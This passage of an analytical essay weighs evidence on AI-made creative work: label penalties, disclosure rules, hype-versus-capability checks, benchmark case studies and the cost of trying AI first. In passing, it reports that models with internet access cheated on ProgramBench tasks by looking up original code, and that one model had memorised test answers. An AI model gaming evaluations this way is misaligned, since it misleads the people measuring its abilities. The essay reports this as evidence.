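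The surveys of players seem to conflict because they asked different questions. Someone can disapprove of AI in games and still buy a good game that uses it. Neither survey's respondents represent all players, since GameDiscoverCo recruited through giveaways and Quantic Foundry surveyed people who had looked at their own gaming profiles and then volunteered to answer more questions.

WN Hub's *Only 8% of gamers are strictly against AI-generated content in Steam games* divides the 31% into 23.3% who are displeased and 8.1% who would never buy such a game. If all of them refused to buy, sales would fall by less than a third, but games that disclose AI use do only about half as well as others. Weaker games and smaller budgets may explain the rest of the gap, or some players who said they didn't mind AI may avoid these games when they shop.

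About half of the 2,100 written answers from players that Carless could analyse accepted AI for some purposes but not others. Help with programming was the most widely accepted use, but 56% still wanted developers to disclose it, so players who want disclosure don't always object to the use.

### Prejudice or a reasonable preference?

One side calls the label effect a prejudice, because the work has not changed. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 people, who found the same artwork less creative and felt less awe when they thought AI had made it. It argues that people are defending the belief that creativity is uniquely human. The prize-winning stories support the charge of prejudice, since readers marked down work that judges had admired. The ratings of colour and shape also support it, because knowing who made a painting doesn't change how bright it is.

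The other side replies that a work's origin is part of what people value. Parents who keep a child's drawing on the fridge would care much less for it if they learned that it came out of a printer, and few would call that prejudice. On this view, people reasonably rate a work lower when they learn that nobody spent long on it or meant anything by it. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* lists further objections, including the use of artists' work to build AI systems and the loss of jobs.

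If people have good reasons to care about origin, the label should mainly affect ratings of things that depend on the maker, and it mostly does. Ratings of price and skill fell most in the 2023 experiment with images, meaning fell more than perception in de Rooij's analysis, and in every experiment where Raj and colleagues measured how authentic a story seemed, that measure accounted for the penalty. But quality ratings fell as well, which suggests that people let a fair judgement about the maker unfairly affect their judgement of the work. The Microsoft engineers similarly rated the same code higher when the label said that a senior engineer had written it.

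The argument from effort has some experimental support too. *Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche et al., 2023) describes earlier research in which people judged machine-made art less harshly after watching videos of robots physically making it. However, readers gave no credit for effort to people who had written with AI's help. They may have assumed those writers did almost nothing, or they may object to any use of AI.

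Label experiments hardly test the objection to how AI's makers treat artists, because the word "AI" brings up every objection at once. Researchers could show two groups the same picture, labelled as AI-made, and tell only one group that the AI's makers had licensed the art it learned from and paid the artists. If that group rated the picture higher, part of the penalty would be a moral judgement.

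How much it should matter that AI made a work depends on what the work is for. A couple who learn that a chatbot wrote their friend's wedding poem have lost something real, while a shopper comparing gazebos has lost very little if the AI-made picture is accurate. The couple are not mistaken to want the poem less, but in either case it is a mistake to rate the craftsmanship of identical work lower because AI made it.

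### What happens as labels become compulsory

The European Union's AI Act now requires some labels. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* reports that AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking what they generate. Those marks are meant for software to detect, so audiences may never see them. The duty to disclose deepfakes (realistic AI-made pictures, sound or video that could pass as genuine) applied from August. Usercentrics, which sells compliance software, notes that the rules exempt AI-assisted content that a person has reviewed before publication, so a novel that its author revised will probably carry no visible label.

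Labels on AI-made images can have the effects lawmakers want. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels made people less likely to believe the claims the images implied and somewhat less willing to share the images. Labels seem to have less effect on arguments in text. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that 92% of participants who saw an author label believed it, but messages about public policy were just as persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert.

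Honestly labeling creative work as AI-made lowers audiences' response to it, slightly in the rating experiments and possibly much more in advertising, where one test found 31.5% fewer clicks. Makers who hide their use of AI avoid this penalty, and only 17% of the players in Carless's survey believed that developers fully disclose AI-made pictures and sound. In GamesRadar+'s *Steam’s required AI disclosure is the right move*, Burgee, the developer of the game Erenshor, defends Steam's rule because players have "a right to choose what they’re supporting". But if audiences punish a little AI help as heavily as a fully generated work, a bare "made with AI" label gives makers no reason to limit their use of AI. A label that described what the people did would let audiences reward that work.

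## How can a real gain in capability be told from hype?

A label describing what people did would also help anyone judging a claim about AI, because that is what people most often leave out when they praise or mock AI work. Six questions are worth asking about any such claim.

- Did the testers choose their measure beforehand? If not, they may have tried several and reported the most flattering. Suppose Ana's posters and the AI's are equally good, and she compares them on ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a win for AI by luck. The chance of at least one false win is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Sceptics make a similar mistake when they pick a new standard each time AI meets the old one.
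- How many failed attempts did somebody throw away? The best of Coca-Cola's 70,000 clips is no guide to a typical clip. Someone who posts the silliest of fifty chatbot answers makes the opposite mistake.
- How much did people direct and repair the work? Without knowing this, it is easy to credit AI with a person's judgement.
- Were the judges blind, and were they human? Judges who know where the work came from may be rating the label, and an AI judge may miss the same faults as the AI worker. At least 65% of the GPT-5.5 freelance work that the Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed was not good enough for the human evaluators.
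- Does the result hold on new tasks and newer models? A model may have memorised the answers to old tasks, and a failure may come from a model that its users have since replaced.
- Do people use the result or pay for it? New apps did eventually flood Apple's store, as Judge had said they should, but total use of new apps stayed flat.

### An enthusiastic claim

Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do on a computer. Mollick teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton business school and had used the model before its release.

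Mollick stated this definition at the start, but he chose the tasks himself and set no pass mark for any of them. He first asked Fable for "the most impressive thing" he could share with readers, so it could choose what it did best. It made a video on the first attempt, using only code. Mollick thinks the video is as good as a human expert could make with code alone, which is an easier standard than an ordinary film has to meet.

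The second task is better evidence. Mollick asked Fable to turn his tiny keyboard, which has a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick, into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for doing this. Fable studied the keyboard's two control apps to learn how to operate the lights, knob and joystick, then wrote six playable games without any help. A game either runs or doesn't, so it matters less here that the judge was not blind. Readers still can't tell how many other experiments Mollick left out.

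Mollick also asked Fable for a website recreating a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He believes the result would have taken people months, and he found no major errors in it. But he calls the first version "accurate and joyless", and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also interpreted poems confidently without considering what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but did not find any of them itself. The finished site is therefore evidence of what Fable can do for a professor who can spot such problems.

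The last question, about use and payment, has no answer yet. Mollick told Fable to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about local parks and water projects before the bidding opened. To write the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick says the plan would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had written it, but he stopped before selling anything because he feared charging customers for a poor product. Fable estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%.

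In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Stephen Downes (2026) found the demonstration convincing, assuming Mollick was honest, but could not afford to repeat it. Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2, more systematically on tasks from its own work. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. This is a good reason not to read "almost AGI" as "almost able to do the job alone", though it doesn't refute Mollick, whose definition allows for some failures.

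Comparing model generations supports Mollick's view. In June, an earlier Fable made games from one vague prompt and a couple of rounds of encouragement or feedback (Mollick, 2026, *What it feels like to work with Mythos*). In November, the keyboard games needed no feedback. The comparison is loose because the games were different, but independent tests also show rapid improvement over those months.

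### A sceptical claim

Sceptics claim that AI can't build a real program from scratch. For *ProgramBench* (2026), Yang, Lieret and colleagues gave nine models 200 finished programs with their documentation, but not their source code, and asked them to write a program that behaves the same way as each one. The programs ranged from small tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. No model fully reproduced any of them.

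The researchers counted a copy as successful only if it passed every hidden test. Half of the programs had 770 tests or more. If a copy had an independent 99.9% chance of passing each test, it would pass all 770 only about 46% of the time. Yang and colleagues defend this strict standard because a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw. But a model can improve a great deal under this standard and still score zero. The researchers also counted copies that passed at least 95% of their tests, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, produced six.

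Nobody discarded bad attempts or repaired the code, and the scoring was automatic, so prejudice against AI could not affect it. The models may have seen the source code of these well-known programs in training, which would have helped them. The main test kept the models offline because, when the researchers allowed internet access, their AI judges flagged the three stronger models they tested for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the original code.

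The test is weakest as evidence of what AI can do with more money and a better set-up. Opus 4.7's runs cost $3.81 per program on average, while GPT-5.4's cost $0.33 and stopped after about 16 of a possible 1,000 steps. Sumner's rewrite of Bun cost about 31 cents per line of the original. At that rate, the median program in this test, at 8,635 lines, would have had a budget of about $2,700. Sumner's agents also had the old source code and other agents to review their translations, so the two results don't conflict.

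These scores are from May 2026, before the release of Fable 5 and several later models. They are good evidence that the models of that spring produced unfinished copies of programs when they worked alone on a budget of a few dollars. But customers rarely need an exact copy of a program they already have, so the scores are weak evidence about whether AI can build useful software.

### When does trying AI first save money?

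A client who tries AI first pays for the attempt (c) and for somebody to check it (r). The work is acceptable with probability p. Otherwise the client throws it away and hires a person at the usual price (H). The average cost is

c + r + (1 − p)H

which is lower than H when

p > (c + r)/H

The Remote Labor Index tests whether a client would accept AI's work in place of a freelancer's, on projects that cost about $600 on average. Excluding the cost of checking the work, an AI attempt that costs $50 therefore breaks even at an acceptance rate of 8.3%, and one that costs $150 breaks even at 25%.

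Evaluators accepted 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8's projects, with a budget of $50 each. A client who tried Opus first and hired a freelancer when it failed would spend an average of $50 on the attempt and $550 on the freelancer, the same $600 as hiring a freelancer immediately. Claude Fable 5 succeeded almost twice as often, at 15.8%, but at $150 per attempt the average total would be about $655, or $55 more than the freelancer alone.

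Checking the AI's work makes both results worse. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes per deliverable. If a client's time is worth $50 an hour, checking adds $9.50 per deliverable, and the break-even rates rise to 9.9% and 26.6%. A real client would probably need longer, because the evaluators had a professional's version to compare with. Mazeika and colleagues also expect checking to take longer as AI's mistakes become harder to see.

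However, $50 and $150 are spending caps, which the Center for AI Safety set high enough that few attempts would reach them. Fable 5's successes were worth about $95 per attempt (15.8% of $600). If the average attempt cost less than that, including checking, trying Fable 5 first would have saved money, but the Center doesn't report the average cost.

The $600 average also hides large differences between projects. Half of them cost $200 or less, while a few cost over $10,000.

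| Price of the human project | Break-even rate for a $50 attempt | Break-even rate for a $150 attempt |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 25% | 75% |
| $600 | 8.3% | 25% |
| $2,000 | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| $10,000 | 0.5% | 1.5% |

If Fable 5 succeeds 15.8% of the time at every price, a $150 attempt pays for itself on projects above about $950. The Center found that the success rate was no lower on projects that took people longer, which suggests that AI may be most worth trying on big jobs. But a big job also takes longer to check, and 38 successes are too few to estimate a separate success rate for each price.

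It also matters which projects succeed. In 2025 the AI agent Manus succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value, or $1,720. The average AI attempt then cost $2.34, so 240 attempts would have cost about $560. Checking them at $9.50 each would have cost another $2,280, which alone is more than the successes were worth.

Clients can do much better by choosing suitable projects. Suppose a client has 100 projects at $600 each, and trying AI on a project costs $150. AI succeeds on half of the 20 that involve sound effects, logos and simple charts, and on 6 of the other 80, for an overall success rate of 16%. Trying it on all 100 costs $15,000 and saves $9,600, a loss of $5,400. Trying it on just the 20 costs $3,000 and saves $6,000, a gain of $3,000. The model is the same in both cases, but the client has to know in advance which projects are suitable. That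 is hard to guess because AI can do well on one task and fail at another that seems equally difficult.

The index probably contains a smaller share of projects suited to AI than the freelance market as a whole. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would have revealed little. The formula also treats a failed attempt as worthless, though a near miss such as Fable 5's ring can lower the cost of having a person do the job.

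The cost of an attempt also changes with each model. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 is considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1 but won't be appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. A client who wants a $200 logo may do best with a cheaper model.

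### Why one snapshot misleads both sides

On 8 November 2026, a reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues wrote that the best agent on the Remote Labor Index had automated 2.5% of projects. That figure was a year old, and the rate had reached 15.8% by July. Even a current score can mislead if it comes from one model. The Decoder notes that Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, behind much older systems, so anyone who tested only that model would have thought AI was getting worse.

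Small early gains are easy to dismiss. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the best rate on the index rose by only 1.7 points, from 2.5% to 4.17%. It then rose by 11.6 points in five months. Todd admits misjudging this kind of growth. When scores grow by a steady proportion, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both double the score, though it looks more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

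Enthusiasts can go wrong by assuming that the rate on the index will keep rising by the same factor. It rose about sixfold in under a year, and another sixfold rise would bring it almost to 100% in 2027. But part of the first rise came from a one-off improvement in test conditions, and no model has yet succeeded at the remaining projects.

Testers can also hide progress by changing the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their set because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The best models' 65% score covers only the remaining tasks. Hong and colleagues count that score as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work, but someone who saw only the score would not know that AI could usually do the task they removed. To follow progress, testers need to keep some old tasks,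 add new ones, and report results on both.

### Who was right about the pace of progress?

Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of forecasts is useful here because the forecasters had to commit to numbers before they knew the results. Most of the forecasts were too low.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
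| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | Most: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
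| AI solving a famous open mathematics problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Most: nothing large yet | Nothing large yet |

Superforecasters have the best record at predicting world events, but they and the general public were furthest off about AI. AI researchers did better. Company leaders, the main group to overestimate AI, were close enough that Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

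Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, underestimated revenue. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. Overall, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Todd may have been too optimistic only about revenue, with $225 billion expected by the end of 2026.

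Todd has an interest in this verdict, because critics had accused him of repeating company hype in an earlier article. Other reviews are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. The survey's one large error was on Cybench, a test of computer-security skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

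Earlier reviews also disagree. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI's future, concluded that most experts were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared researchers' predictions for 32 milestones with what happened and judged them "just right" overall. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that forecasters in a prediction tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The pattern today is broadly similar, with test scores exceeding expectations while the effect on the economy is still small.

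Many people on both sides are also overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that at most half of them could be right, whatever happened.

This record is a good reason to doubt anyone who says AI will soon stop improving. It is much weaker evidence about films, games or songs, because none of the measures Todd scored tracks whether an audience enjoyed anything.

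### Who gains by exaggerating or dismissing AI?

AI companies need customers and investors, so they publicise the tests on which they score highest and the demonstrations that went well. They also benefit from vague language. Karpf recalls an old joke that people said "machine learning" for what computers could already do and "artificial intelligence" for what they couldn't. Since about 2022 the industry has used "AI" for both, so the reliability of older tools such as spam filters can make unproven promises sound more believable.

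Investors who own shares in AI companies gain when others expect more from AI, and those who have bet on a fall in share prices gain when others doubt it. A start-up that wants funding has a reason to call an ordinary product AI, a practice known as AI washing. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* finds widespread AI washing and inflated valuations alongside real technical breakthroughs, so a bubble in share prices would not prove that the technology is poor.

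People who write about AI have milder versions of these motives. Mollick's article opens by thanking readers for making his new book a bestseller. A reviewer with early access may worry about losing it, though Eric Topol, introducing *Ethan Mollick on AI* (2026), says that no AI company funds him. Critics have reputations tied to past predictions and readers who expect criticism. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus will find it harder than a newcomer would to say that Schmidt was right.

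Illustrators, writers and programmers can lose income to AI, so they have a reason to tell clients that its work is bad. When they ask lawmakers for protection, they have a reason to say that it is good enough to replace them. But they also know the work best. The professionals who complained about the wheels on Coca-Cola's trucks were right, even though System1's viewers didn't mind them.

Rivals have motives too, as do firms that sell remedies, such as Deezer and Cognition. Most of the researchers behind *ProgramBench* work at Meta, and all nine models they tested came from Meta's competitors. None of this makes their results wrong, and their published methods let others check for bias.

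Evidence deserves extra weight when it goes against the interests of whoever published it. OpenAI showed that its own GPT-5.2 had memorised answers to a coding test, and System1, whose business is scoring advertisements, gave AI almost no credit for the top score that Coca-Cola's 2025 film received. Karpf, a longstanding sceptic, accepts that AI coding tools are useful. Mollick described a dull website and a business that never made a sale.
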